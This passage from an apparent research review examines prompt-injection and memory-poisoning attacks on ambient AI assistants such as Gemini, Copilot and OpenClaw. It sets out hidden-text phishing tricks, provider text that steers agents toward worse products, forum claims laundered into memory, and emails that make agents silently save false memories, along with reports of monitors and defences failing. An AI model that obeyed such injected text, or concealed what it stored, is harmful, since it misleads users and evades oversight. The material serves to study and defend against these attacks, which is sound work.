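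None of this evidence comes from an ambient agent in daily use, and there appear to be no published figures on how Spark's users respond to its requests. Spark may send requests less often than a coding agent. But a scheduled task can send one while its user is asleep or in a meeting, and by the time they see it they may have forgotten what the task was for.

### What the request shows

People approve fewer unsafe actions when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. Participants who saw only a short description of the action approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. A fourth interface presented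 the same facts but summarized what the action would do with the data, and its users approved 24 percent, though the difference between 32.5 and 24 percent could be due to chance.

The extra care slowed participants down, from a median of 16 seconds per decision with the simplest interface to 33 with the fullest. They also refused 14 percent of legitimate requests instead of 8 percent. A user might accept that for a few payments a week, but not for every message in an inbox. Real users would probably also be less alert than these volunteers, who faced an unsafe request half the time.

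The information in an approval request also has to be true. If the assistant writes the request, an attacker who controls the assistant can influence the wording. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an agent that has to email a report to its user's boss. An attacker makes the agent add a blind copy to another address, and the agent's request for approval mentions only the boss. All 15 language models acting as reviewers approved this request, but all 15 refused when separate software built the request from the actual email and showed both recipients.

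Across all tests, the models went from catching 30 percent of attacks to catching 98 percent, though they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Kodathala and colleagues did not test people, so the results show how much the source of the text matters but not how many users would spot the second recipient. Google's help page explains when Spark asks for confirmation, but it does not specify whether the model or separate software writes the question.

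Even an accurate confirmation request may not prompt a user to check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, including an email assistant, without telling them it was a security test. Only 8.6 percent noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. For an outgoing email, the request might show the recipient's address and the attached file instead of a general caution about AI mistakes.

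### Replacing the reviewer

Anthropic's alternative is to allow routine actions and have a separate model, instead of the user, review the riskier ones. In Anthropic's test, this reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside content it has read. This prevents instructions injected into an email from reaching the reviewer directly, and prevents a compromised agent from using its explanations to get an action approved.

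The reviewer still has to decide what the user agreed to. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorized the action. Broad standing instructions would probably make it harder to determine what the user had authorized. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

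### Harm that no single request reveals

A series of harmless-looking steps can produce a result the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has little reason to refuse. The fullest interface helped by showing where the file's contents came from. But when the problem depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with that interface, the same number as with the plain log.

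Spark can add items to Google Tasks without the user's confirmation, which could allow a similar problem. Instructions injected into an email might make Spark add "pay the new supplier" to the user's to-do list. If the user asked Spark to work through the list a week later, they would see a payment request that matched an item on it. Nobody has reported such an attack, and a user who checked the supplier's details could still stop it.

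Some attacks only change what Gemini tells the user. In one of the 2025 experiments, the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, and Gemini replied by recommending and linking to a crowdfunding project that the attacker had chosen. The user had no action to approve, because Gemini sent nothing and changed no data.

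## Summaries and recommendations shaped by the sender

Criminals have also tried to change what an assistant tells its user. On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails with some text written for the inbox's owner and some for the AI assistant that summarizes the inbox.

### Phishing emails with two readers

The email Barracuda analysed looked like ordinary internal mail. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that its sender and recipient addresses were identical. It also came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past reputation-based filters. It targeted the human reader with a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and included the password. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malware.

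The hidden text was written for the assistant. If the recipient ignored the email and later asked for an inbox summary, the text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda listed four common ways to hide such text: HTML comments, styling that makes words invisible, Base64 encoding (which turns text into a string of letters and digits), and zero-width characters (which take up no space on the screen). Arntz points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (2026) that whether the text reaches the model depends on how the assistant's software extracts the email.

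Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to falsely list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action in its summary. An employee who made the change could end up paying the attacker. Arntz reads this as an attempt to make the fraudulent request look like the assistant's own recommendation. Another example was a CV with hidden text telling a screening tool to score the applicant 10 out of 10, much like the CV David C imagined.

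All of this is evidence only of attempts. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither Mascellino nor Arntz mentions an assistant that followed the sender's instructions or an employee who paid.

### False alerts in Copilot and Gemini

In March 2026, researchers at the security firm Permiso reported that a similar method worked on Microsoft Copilot. KnowBe4's *Attackers Can Trick AI Assistants Into Displaying Phishing Messages* (2026) describes the stages. The attacker sends a harmless-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot in hidden or barely visible text. When the recipient clicks "Summarize", the summary includes an "Action Required" section that looks like a security notice from Microsoft. Copilot could also use internal company information to tailor the notice to the recipient.

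Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at Permiso, found it less interesting that Copilot followed the sender's instructions than that the false notice became much more convincing inside Copilot's own window, as Underhill reports in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Apollo Raines, a developer whom Arntz quotes, thinks people have learned to distrust email but not their AI assistants. Both comments are impressions rather than measurements.

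Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) connects Ahmeti's finding to CVE-2026-26133, a flaw that Microsoft has fixed and that STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists as not exploited. The official severity score fits this kind of harm poorly because the scoring system measures damage to data and systems and has no category for misleading a person. The score classifies the flaw as information disclosure, with a high threat to confidentiality and a low threat to integrity.

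Google's Gemini had shown a similar weakness in 2025, displaying a false security alert when a user clicked "Summarise this email", according to iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Google had published mitigations that June, but Marco Figueroa of 0din, a programme that collects reports of AI security flaws, said the technique still worked. Both attacks depend on the user requesting a summary, whereas a scheduled agent would write one without being asked and might save the false claim to memory.

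### Misleading the software that sorts mail

Senders can also influence how software labels a message, sometimes without giving it any instructions. In July 2026 Barracuda reported more than a million phishing emails that used "text salting", an old trick against spam filters. The sender adds a large amount of harmless text that the filter reads but the recipient cannot see (Cyber Daily, *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks*, 2026). This text can outweigh the fraudulent part when the filter judges the whole message. A defence that looks for commands would find nothing, because the email contains none. Barracuda counted the emails it identified, so we cannot tell from its figure how many reached a reader.

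A phishing email from August 2025 contained hidden text that resembled a prompt for a language model. The text seemed intended to confuse or delay the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious mail. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* reports that the analyst who examined the email could not rule out that the text was noise or a false lead.

### Steering an agent that gives advice

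A software company or an event organizer with no criminal intent may still want to influence an assistant to favour its offer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested whether such a provider could steer proactive agents, which make suggestions without being asked each time.

The provider in the experiments can write only the material attached to its own product, which the agent reads when it compares options. The provider cannot see the user's data or change the facts listed about any product. But the agent has information about the user, so the provider can write the same general instructions for everyone and leave the agent to fill in the personal details.

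The instructions steer the agent in three ways. Target Control tells it to build its proposal around the provider's product, called the target. Private Binding has it look through information it is already allowed to read, such as the user's notes, and connect that information to features the product really has. Prospective Support has it offer follow-up help, such as a checklist or a setup plan for the target. A good assistant already suggests options, tailors them to its user and offers follow-up help, and the attack redirects this behaviour to benefit the provider.

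The researchers wrote 36 kinds of task, covering consumer, travel, software and organizational decisions. They used 12 to develop the experiment and kept 24 for the tests. Each of the 24 came with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, for a total of 144 test blocks per condition. Each profile listed four firm requirements, along with preferences and past experience, and the agent had three products to compare. The target always met the user's firm requirements. It was better than its rivals in a third of the blocks, had real advantages and drawbacks in another third, and was weaker and more expensive in the rest.

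The tasks ran in three existing environments for proactive agents. In PARE, the agent works among simulated apps and can read the user's notes. TGL first determines whether the user needs help, so in some episodes the agent makes no proposal. ProPerSim retrieves relevant memories about the user and passes them to the agent. GPT-5 was the agent in all three. Six models took turns playing the user: GPT-5 itself, two other American models (Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and three Chinese models (GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). In each episode, the agent could make one proposal and the user could make one decision. Only an explicit choice of the target counted as acceptance.

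### How often users accepted the target

When the provider's text used all three levers, simulated users accepted the target more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user. The average gains over neutral text were 77.4 percentage points in PARE, 47.0 in TGL and 33.7 in ProPerSim. The researchers also tested five other models as the assistant, with GPT-5 as the simulated user. The table shows the average percentage of episodes in which the user accepted the target, before and after the provider added its instructions.

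| Environment | GPT-5 as assistant | Five other assistants |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5 → 86.9 | 33.8 → 61.7 |
| TGL | 15.9 → 62.8 | 22.1 → 55.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0 → 60.6 | 27.1 → 53.8 |

The gain of 77.4 points probably overstates how far a provider could divert a capable assistant. With neutral text, GPT-5 almost never linked the target to the user's notes in PARE, and its proposals rarely persuaded anyone. When GPT-5 also played the user, it accepted one of the three products in only 36 percent of episodes with neutral text, compared with 90 percent under attack. The instructions therefore made GPT-5's proposals more persuasive as well as changing which product it recommended. The other five assistants usually drew on the notes without prompting when they recommended the target, and their average gain in PARE was 27.9 points. The researchers also found gains of about 27 to 34 points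 in ProPerSim, and gains of this size better indicate the effect on assistants that already personalize their advice.

The clearest sign of harm comes from tests where the target was the weaker and more expensive product. With neutral text and GPT-5 as the assistant, no simulated user accepted the target. Under attack, acceptance ranged from 50 to 90 percent in PARE, 13 to 58 percent in TGL and 17 to 29 percent in ProPerSim, depending on which model played the user.

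One of these tests concerned an API gateway, software that handles incoming requests for an online service. The target, a fictional product called Rivo, would take 154 hours of engineering work, compared with 134 and 140 for its rivals, and offered only basic monitoring and documentation. With neutral text, GPT-5 recommended a rival and marked Rivo "Not recommended". Under attack, it recommended Rivo, noting that Rivo suited the user's small policy file and would not require changes to client software, which had caused the user trouble before. GPT-5 also offered to draft the configuration, and the simulated user accepted.

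### Which lever mattered most

The researchers tested each lever separately, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the user accepted the target.

| Provider's instructions | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 23.6 | 27.1 |
| Advance the target | 43.8 | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Advance it and tie it to the user | 79.9 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
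| Advance it and offer follow-up help | 34.0 | 25.7 | 45.1 |
| All three | 88.2 | 56.9 | 55.6 |

Tying the target to the user's situation added the most, except in ProPerSim, where the agent already received personal information and the gain was small. Offers of help raised acceptance only when the agent had also made a personal case for the product, and they added more when the target was weak.

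The personal case also seems to have discouraged simulated users from comparing products themselves. When the provider's text only told the agent in PARE to promote the target product, the agent recommended another product in 2 percent of episodes, but users chose a product other than the target in 26 percent. With all three levers, users chose another product in 1.4 percent of episodes.

The gain could also have come from more detailed proposals, so Wang and colleagues replayed saved proposals from 43 of the PARE tests to the simulated user. The user accepted 55.8 percent of proposals that only advanced the target, and expanding them to about twice the length raised this to just 60.5 percent. The user accepted 90.7 percent of proposals that also tied the target to the user, even though these were shorter than the originals. When the researchers substituted a configuration that didn't fit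 the user, the user rejected every proposal, regardless of length. The attack therefore worked best when the agent described the user's needs accurately.

The ranking of the levers depends on the model. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant in PARE, offers of help raised acceptance from 58.3 to 75.0 percent, while tying the target to the user raised it only to 62.5 percent. Combining all three levers still gave the highest acceptance in every environment.

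### When the user objects

Real advice often takes more than one exchange, so the researchers also ran 25 longer tasks in PARE, each with up to five exchanges. The provider wanted the user to do something inconvenient, such as attend an event, take on unpaid work or join a weekly group. The user could read the provider's notice, but the injected text was in metadata that only the assistant read.

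With GPT-5 in both roles, the assistant supported the provider's goal at some point in 92 percent of conversations, up from 32 percent. The user gave full approval in six conversations (24 percent), up from two (8 percent). When the user resisted, the assistant's next reply still favoured the goal 31 percent of the time, up from 21 percent.

In one task, a software company asked to publish a thank-you note the user had sent to its support staff. With the injected text, Gemini 3 Pro recommended agreeing. The user refused, saying the note was private feedback. Gemini replied that the company could use only a first name and omit the user's employer, and asked whether the user would reconsider. The reply also included the refusal letter the user had asked for, and Gemini accepted the decision after a second refusal. Without the injected text, it drafted the letter after the first refusal.

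The assistant became more persistent in all five model pairings, but the effect on decisions was inconsistent. Full approval rose in three pairings, stayed at zero in one and fell in another. With 25 conversations per condition, a difference of one or two conversations could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant assistant. It opened with the provider's recommendation in 44 percent of conversations, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in at least 88 percent.

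### Simulated users and real people

Wang and colleagues did not test any defences or try to make their injections as effective as possible. GPT-5, their main assistant, was more than a year old when the paper appeared, so newer models may respond differently. Only one of the three providers in each test injected instructions. In a real market the others might too, and the effects could partly cancel out.

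The simulated users are a larger limitation. On the same tasks in TGL with neutral text, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the target in 1.4 percent of episodes and Gemini 3 Pro in 35.4 percent. Acceptance therefore depends heavily on which model plays the user, and none of the rates estimates how often people would accept. The targets also always met the user's firm requirements, so the experiments show only that a provider can steer someone to a worse product that still works. The rejected proposals in the replay suggest that steering someone to an unusable product would be much harder.

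An experiment suggests that an assistant's recommendations can change people's choices too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 eBook readers choose a book from a large catalogue, after randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent of people chose one. With a chatbot that also listed them first but described every book neutrally, the share rose only to 26.8 percent. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent did, and fewer than one in four noticed any bias.

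When people were warned in advance and the books were labelled "Sponsored", the figure fell to 55.5 percent, but the drop could be due to chance. A label would help even less against an outside provider, because the company running the assistant would not know that anyone was promoting the product.

Wang and colleagues show that an outside provider can make an assistant promote products by injecting instructions. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment shows that people follow the recommendations of an assistant instructed to promote products, but the researchers gave the chatbot its instructions directly, as the company running it might. Neither study tests whether real people follow an assistant that an outsider has manipulated, and choosing a book for a research study involves much lower stakes than most purchases.

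### Why true statements can still mislead

The agent does not have to lie to the user for these attacks to work. Wang and colleagues disguised their injected text as a platform rule or a saved user preference, but they instructed the agent to give the user only real facts. The claim that Rivo worked without changes to client software, for example, was true. An adviser working for the user would still have recommended a cheaper and better rival, as GPT-5 did when the provider did not try to influence its recommendation.

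This result is an alignment cost because the provider's wishes changed the recommendation while the products and the user's needs stayed the same. The researchers could detect the change because they ran each test with and without the injected text, but a user receives only one recommendation, with nothing to compare it to. Checking each sentence for errors would not reveal the bias, because it lies in the agent's choice of facts and the weight it gave them.

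Salvi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their chatbots' messages. Outright false claims were rare. The techniques most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. The researchers did not control which techniques the chatbots used, so they could not establish that these techniques caused the choices.

Customers know that a salesperson works for the shop, but people give an agent their private notes because they expect it to work for them. The agent can use those notes to make a more convincing case for the provider. One might object that users can still say no, as customers can, and the book experiment gives this some support. People whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as others to keep their book when the researchers offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship,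 the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, so most people who had kept it stood by their choice. In the tests with a weak target, however, the user ended up with a more expensive and less capable product, which is a loss even if they never regret the choice.

### Why controls on actions do not help

Many defences check what an agent does and block forbidden tool calls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences do not stop an injection that produces only text, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL, a prominent defence of this type, explicitly excludes these harms from its goals.

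In Wang and colleagues' experiments, software checking the agent's tool calls would have had nothing to block. The agent read product records and the user's notes, both of which it needed for the task, and then wrote to its user. The provider benefited from the private notes without receiving them, so blocking every route for stolen data would have made no difference. Keeping the agent away from the notes would prevent it from personalizing advice, and would weaken the attack but not stop it. When the provider's text only told GPT-5 to advance the target in PARE, GPT-5 made no personal case for it, yet acceptance rose from 11.8 to 43.8 percent.

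Cleaning the content before the model reads it is more promising. Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters. Removing the metadata would have stopped the injections in the longer conversations. Raines thinks cleaning is worthwhile but calls it an arms race, because each new way of encoding text opens another gap. Removing hidden text also wouldn't catch instructions that a provider could write in plain view, in a product description the user is unlikely to read.

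User approval gives little protection against a misleading recommendation, because the provider wants the user to agree. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendor details, which would stop an assistant from making such a change on its own. In the invoice email, though, the attacker wanted the employee to make the change. An approver who relied on the same summary could make the same mistake. Phoning the vendor on a number already on file would probably reveal the fraud.

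## OpenClaw: background reading that enters memory

To steer a single recommendation, a provider needs its text to be in the agent's context when the agent gives the advice. But text that the agent saves to long-term memory can influence advice days later, when the agent may no longer have any record of who wrote it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) showed that this can happen in OpenClaw without any injected instruction.

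### Heartbeats and the shared session

At each heartbeat, or scheduled background run, OpenClaw sends the model a prompt, which the model processes like a user message. The model then calls tools to read the outside sources it monitors, such as an inbox, a news feed or a forum. The user doesn't see any of the run unless something needs attention.

By default, heartbeats run in the agent's main session, the same one the user chats in. A session is the record of messages and tool results that the software sends to the model with each request. A forum post that the agent read at 3 a.m. can therefore still be in the model's prompt when the user asks a question at 9 a.m. Sharing a session lets the agent continue the earlier conversation and raise whatever now matters to the user. But nothing in the session cleanly separates what the user said from what a stranger wrote, and the user may not know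 that the agent read the post.

The session is short-term memory and lasts until OpenClaw or the user resets it. Long-term memory is a set of text files, chiefly one named MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw loads into new sessions. The agent writes to these files when the user asks or when it decides to. Some configurations also prompt it to store lasting memories before the software compresses a long conversation.

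### How a claim loses its source

One scenario in the March study involves passport-saml, a software library that handles logins. Version 3.2.1 has a published flaw that lets an attacker bypass its signature check, and version 3.2.2 is safe.

The false claim begins as a pinned forum post reporting that version 3.2.1 has passed every test and that all teams should adopt it. Several commenters agree. The agent reads the thread during a heartbeat, finds nothing urgent and stays silent. After some unrelated work, the user asks the agent to save everything important from the session. The agent may write in its notes that 3.2.1 is the recommended version, without mentioning the forum. When the user asks in a new session which version to install, the agent recommends 3.2.1 based on its own notes.

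Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering". If the user had asked the agent to look up the right version, the agent would probably have linked to the forum thread, and the user could have judged how far to trust it. Once the claim is in memory, the user sees the answer without its source, as if it were the assistant's own knowledge.

### A replica social network

The researchers chose a social network as the outside source because an attacker can reach many agents there with one post. Moltbook, a forum whose members are mostly AI agents, had launched in late January 2026. The team built a private replica, MissClaw, from Moltbook's open-source code to avoid exposing other people's agents to false claims. Each run had its own new forum, and the team reset the platform between runs.

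Five OpenClaw agents took part, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They differed only in their persona files, which made each agent bold, cheerful, curious, wise or sceptical.

The nine scenarios covered software, finance and academic research. In the software cases, a post recommended a version with a known flaw. In the financial cases, a post compared invented cryptocurrency services and favoured the one with a hidden weakness. In the academic cases, forum members praised a paper that does not exist. Each agent later received an ordinary request, such as choosing where to invest $200,000 or listing the key papers on a subject. Another copy of Haiku 4.5 judged whether the agent had acted on the false claim without mentioning the risk, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts.

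### What made the claim convincing

In the first study, an agent read one manipulated post during a heartbeat and immediately answered a related question in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member wrote the post, and whether the comments all agreed or at least one raised a doubt.

Apparent consensus mattered more than authority. A dissenting comment sharply reduced the effect even when a moderator had written the post, and posts by ordinary members still misled many agents if every comment agreed. This helps attackers, because opening several accounts to agree with their own posts is much easier than becoming a moderator.

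The table shows how often each persona was misled when a moderator wrote the post and all the comments agreed.

| Persona | Without web search (%) | With web search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Cheerful | 58.3 | 52.8 |
| Curious | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Wise | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| Sceptical | 16.7 | 11.1 |

The peak rate of 61 percent in the paper's abstract is for the bold persona, and the average across all five personas is 47 percent. The sceptical persona's file contained instructions to ask for sources and a warning that a popular belief can be false, which directly countered the most effective signal. Changing a persona file is easy, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the sceptical agent also rejected true information.

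Averaged over the personas, web search reduced the rate from 38 to 27 percent for the invented papers but raised it from 48 to 55 percent for the financial services. The agents decided whether to search. Some didn't, and others searched but still trusted the forum. A search can reveal that a paper is missing from a conference's proceedings, but there is little to find about a made-up financial service. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 12 runs per persona in each domain, so one run changes a persona's figure by about eight points.

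### From the session to long-term memory

The second study tested whether a claim could persist beyond the session. Each agent read a post with both social signals and did some unrelated tasks. The researchers then asked it to save its memories, varying how forcefully they worded the request. Finally, they opened a new session and asked the related question.

In the third study, the manipulated post was one of 20 in a feed that kept growing with harmless posts. OpenClaw also trims old tool results from the session to save space, so the claim could disappear before the agent saved anything. The table gives the results of both studies without web search, as percentages of runs.

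| Request to save | One post: saved | One post: misled later | Feed: saved | Feed: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 26.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Polite request | 40.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Direct instruction | 64.4 | 42.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Explicit request naming MEMORY.md | 91.1 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

None of the requests mentioned the forum. The user only wanted to keep a record of the day's work, and the agent included the stranger's claim in it.

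In the control condition (top row), agents that had saved nothing never gave the misleading answer in a new session, so the later errors came from the saved notes and not from the model's own ignorance. Users who never ask for a save may still be at risk, because OpenClaw can also prompt the agent to store memories before it compresses a long conversation. The study gives no separate figures for that step.

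The highest figures, 91 and 76 percent, come from a request to review the whole session and save any useful findings to the memory file. Few users would phrase it that way. A polite request to save what the agent had learned led to later errors in about a quarter of runs. Web search lowered the 76 percent figure to 42 percent. Most of that improvement was in the financial cases, where search had not helped in the first study, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

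The feed is closer to what a real heartbeat reads, since most posts and emails are harmless. It cut the later error rate to 18 percent at most. Agents still saved the false financial claims in 60 percent of runs after the explicit request, and they gave bad advice in a third of all runs in that group. These figures appear to come from 45 runs per row, or 15 per domain, so the dip between the polite request and the direct instruction could easily be due to chance.

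All the agents used the same small model, and stronger models may be harder to fool. On the other hand, the researchers wrote each post only once, while a determined attacker would adapt posts to an agent's behaviour.

### No instruction for a filter to find

The forum posts did not address an AI, hide text or try to take over a tool. Like the text-salted phishing emails, they contained nothing that a filter for injected commands would detect.

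*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured this limit on Aegis, a memory system for AI agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. The test used 120 questions about a user's past conversations. Adding 360 false statements to the stored memories, about 1.2 percent of the total, reduced the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 percent. One of these statements gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account. Aegis screens everything before storing it, and its strongest configuration caught 83 percent of the indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. The filter could recognize a false statement only if it already had the correct answer, in which case the agent would not need the memory.

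### Emails that plant a memory in secret

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), by largely the same team, studies an attack that does use injected instructions. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The email has to make the agent save a false memory without mentioning it, then act on that memory in a later session.

The researchers built 108 test cases around a working mail server. In each case, the agent checked an inbox containing harmless messages and one from the attacker. The false memories were made-up facts or user preferences that could harm, for example, the user's health, finances or computer security. In a new session, the researchers then asked an ordinary question to which the false memory was relevant.

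To write the emails, they trained a small language model by trial and error against a simulated assistant, using 52 of the cases. They tested it on the other 56. An attack counted as a full success only if it achieved all three goals.

| Agent | Full success, background run (%) | Full success, user asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Agent built on Claude Code SDK, with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4 | 48.2 |

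Five simpler injections, which the researchers wrote by hand, never succeeded against either agent. A developer who tested only those would have concluded that both were safe.

The attack was more successful in background runs with all six models in the study. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the agent saved the false memory about equally often in both modes (96 and 95 percent). But its replies showed signs of the attack in 18 percent of user-started runs and in no background runs. Background reading therefore helped the attacker mainly by removing the user's chance to notice the attack.

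The rates do not apply to every false memory an attacker might choose. The researchers began with 200 cases and kept the 108 in which a memory placed directly in OpenClaw's files changed its later answer. They also assumed that the email had got past any spam filter.

Existing defences did poorly. A detector that inspected each email missed 92 percent of the attacks. A program that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93 percent on OpenClaw and 40 percent on the Claude Code agent. Even a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text saved the false memory in 49 percent of cases.

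### Running heartbeats in a separate session

The March paper suggests four defences but does not test them: isolated heartbeat sessions, records of where memories came from, more visible background activity, and stricter checks before an agent uses a background memory in a sensitive task.

They used the January 24, 2026 version of OpenClaw. In February, a proposed fix addressed part of the problem by removing from the session record any heartbeats that ended with nothing to report. On March 14, the developer George Zhang (2026) added an option to run each heartbeat in a new session. The stated reason was cost, since a heartbeat that didn't carry the whole conversation would use 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of about 100,000.

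OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation says the option is off by default. It also says that a run can finish silently and still leave a short note for the model to read at the user's next message. OpenClaw has since replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs. However, its *Heartbeat migration* guide says that a new installation gets a "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes and still uses the agent's main conversation.

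No one appears to have published a repeat of the March experiments with isolated heartbeats. Isolation should prevent the effect in the first study, because the forum post would never enter the user's conversation. The post would also be absent when the user later asks the agent to save the session. Isolation would not stop a background run from writing to the memory files itself, as the agent did in the email attack.

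Attacks of that kind can carry over to a new installation through memory files alone. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin et al., 2026) tested this by having OpenClaw read an attacker's message, then copying only the memory files into a new installation with no conversation history. The attack still succeeded in 97 of 120 trials.

### Checking what the agent writes

Ma and colleagues' attacks look like routine updates. In one scenario, an email presents an extra address as part of the normal procedure for sending messages. The agent saves this as a standing rule and, in a later session, blind-copies the address on an email the user asked it to send. In the other scenarios, the agent copies chat messages to an extra destination or trusts the attacker's source of information over the official one. Half the trials began with a user's request and half with a heartbeat, and the attacks worked about equally well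 in both.

The researchers compared several defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6, adapting the existing ones to OpenClaw's memory. The totals below cover all four scenarios.

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 97 |
| MELON | Blocks actions the agent would take even without the user's request | 97 |
| Watcher | Reviews each proposed change to memory | 82 |
| ClawGuard | Checks tool calls against rules derived from the task | 72 |
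| PrivSep | Has a reader without privileged tools pass a summary to the part that acts | 60 |
| ZoneClaw | Stores outside claims without letting them guide actions | 0 |

Watcher, the closest of these to a control on memory writes, stopped few attacks because a plausible office procedure looks worth remembering. PrivSep failed half the time because the false rule survived in the summary. Other screening methods have done better on other attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories shifted the answers of ten undefended agents in 55 to 67 percent of cases, and that sanitizing the memory reduced this to 27 percent. Memories from tools or other agents were more dangerous than those from users.

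ZoneClaw, the researchers' own design, lets the agent remember an outside claim but not act on it. It divides memory into three zones. The first holds the user's policy, which no agent can change. The second, the trusted zone, holds facts and procedures, and the third, the untrusted zone, holds outside claims along with their sources. The Observer reads outside content and can write only to the untrusted zone. The Planner and the Executor, which handle the user's request, work from the policy and the trusted zone. Only the Gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted zone, after checking it against material the attacker cannot edit.

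The agent still completed the user's task in 114 of the 120 trials. The design needed both the zones and the Gatekeeper. When the researchers removed the distinction between zones, attacks succeeded in 39 of 60 trials. When they kept the zones but promoted every claim automatically, attacks succeeded in 34 of 60. They also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw, one that planted false evidence of approval and one that split the rule into innocent-looking pieces. Both failed in all 15 trials, but the researchers tested them only in the email scenario.

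ZoneClaw might be less effective against the plain false facts used in the March study. In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted every harmless fact and none of the attacker's procedures, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it judged claims by the actions requested in them. A statement that version 3.2.1 is stable contains no suspicious request, and nobody has tested whether the Gatekeeper would hold it back when the trusted zone contains nothing on the subject. The prototype also enforces its boundaries with prompts and plugins, which are weaker than operating system controls.

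### Provenance tags

A memory system can instead label each item with its source and give outside material less weight. *SMSR* (2026) proves that a filter which ignores provenance when it retrieves memories cannot offer a meaningful guarantee against an adaptive attacker. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a confidently worded false claim can earn high trust, so wording is a poor substitute for a source. The paper proposes capping an item's trust at the level of its source and keeping that cap when other components pass the item on. This would address source laundering, in which the agent's own summary makes a stranger's claim look like the agent's knowledge.

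A correct label still leaves the question of how much weight to give it. In Aegis, each memory's rank depends mainly on its similarity to the question and the trust level of its source. The score includes

*w*<sub>s</sub> × similarity + *w*<sub>t</sub> × trust,

where the two weights set the balance. The user's own conversations have a trust level of 0.7 and outside content has 0. With other things equal, an outside memory outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity exceeds 0.7 × *w*<sub>t</sub> / *w*<sub>s</sub>.

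With the default weights (0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity), the required lead was 0.175. Karunanidhi's false statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32. The default setting therefore raised accuracy only from 30 percent to 31.7 percent. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the required lead to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5 percent.

In a test where the true answers came from outside and no statements were false, the stronger setting cut accuracy from 86 to 4 percent, because the system no longer retrieved any of the memories that contained the answers. An inbox assistant would often have this problem, since a new delivery date or a changed flight time usually arrives in someone else's email. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that can come from outside, instead of lowering the scores of outside memories, but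 has not tested this.

### Confirmation and audit logs

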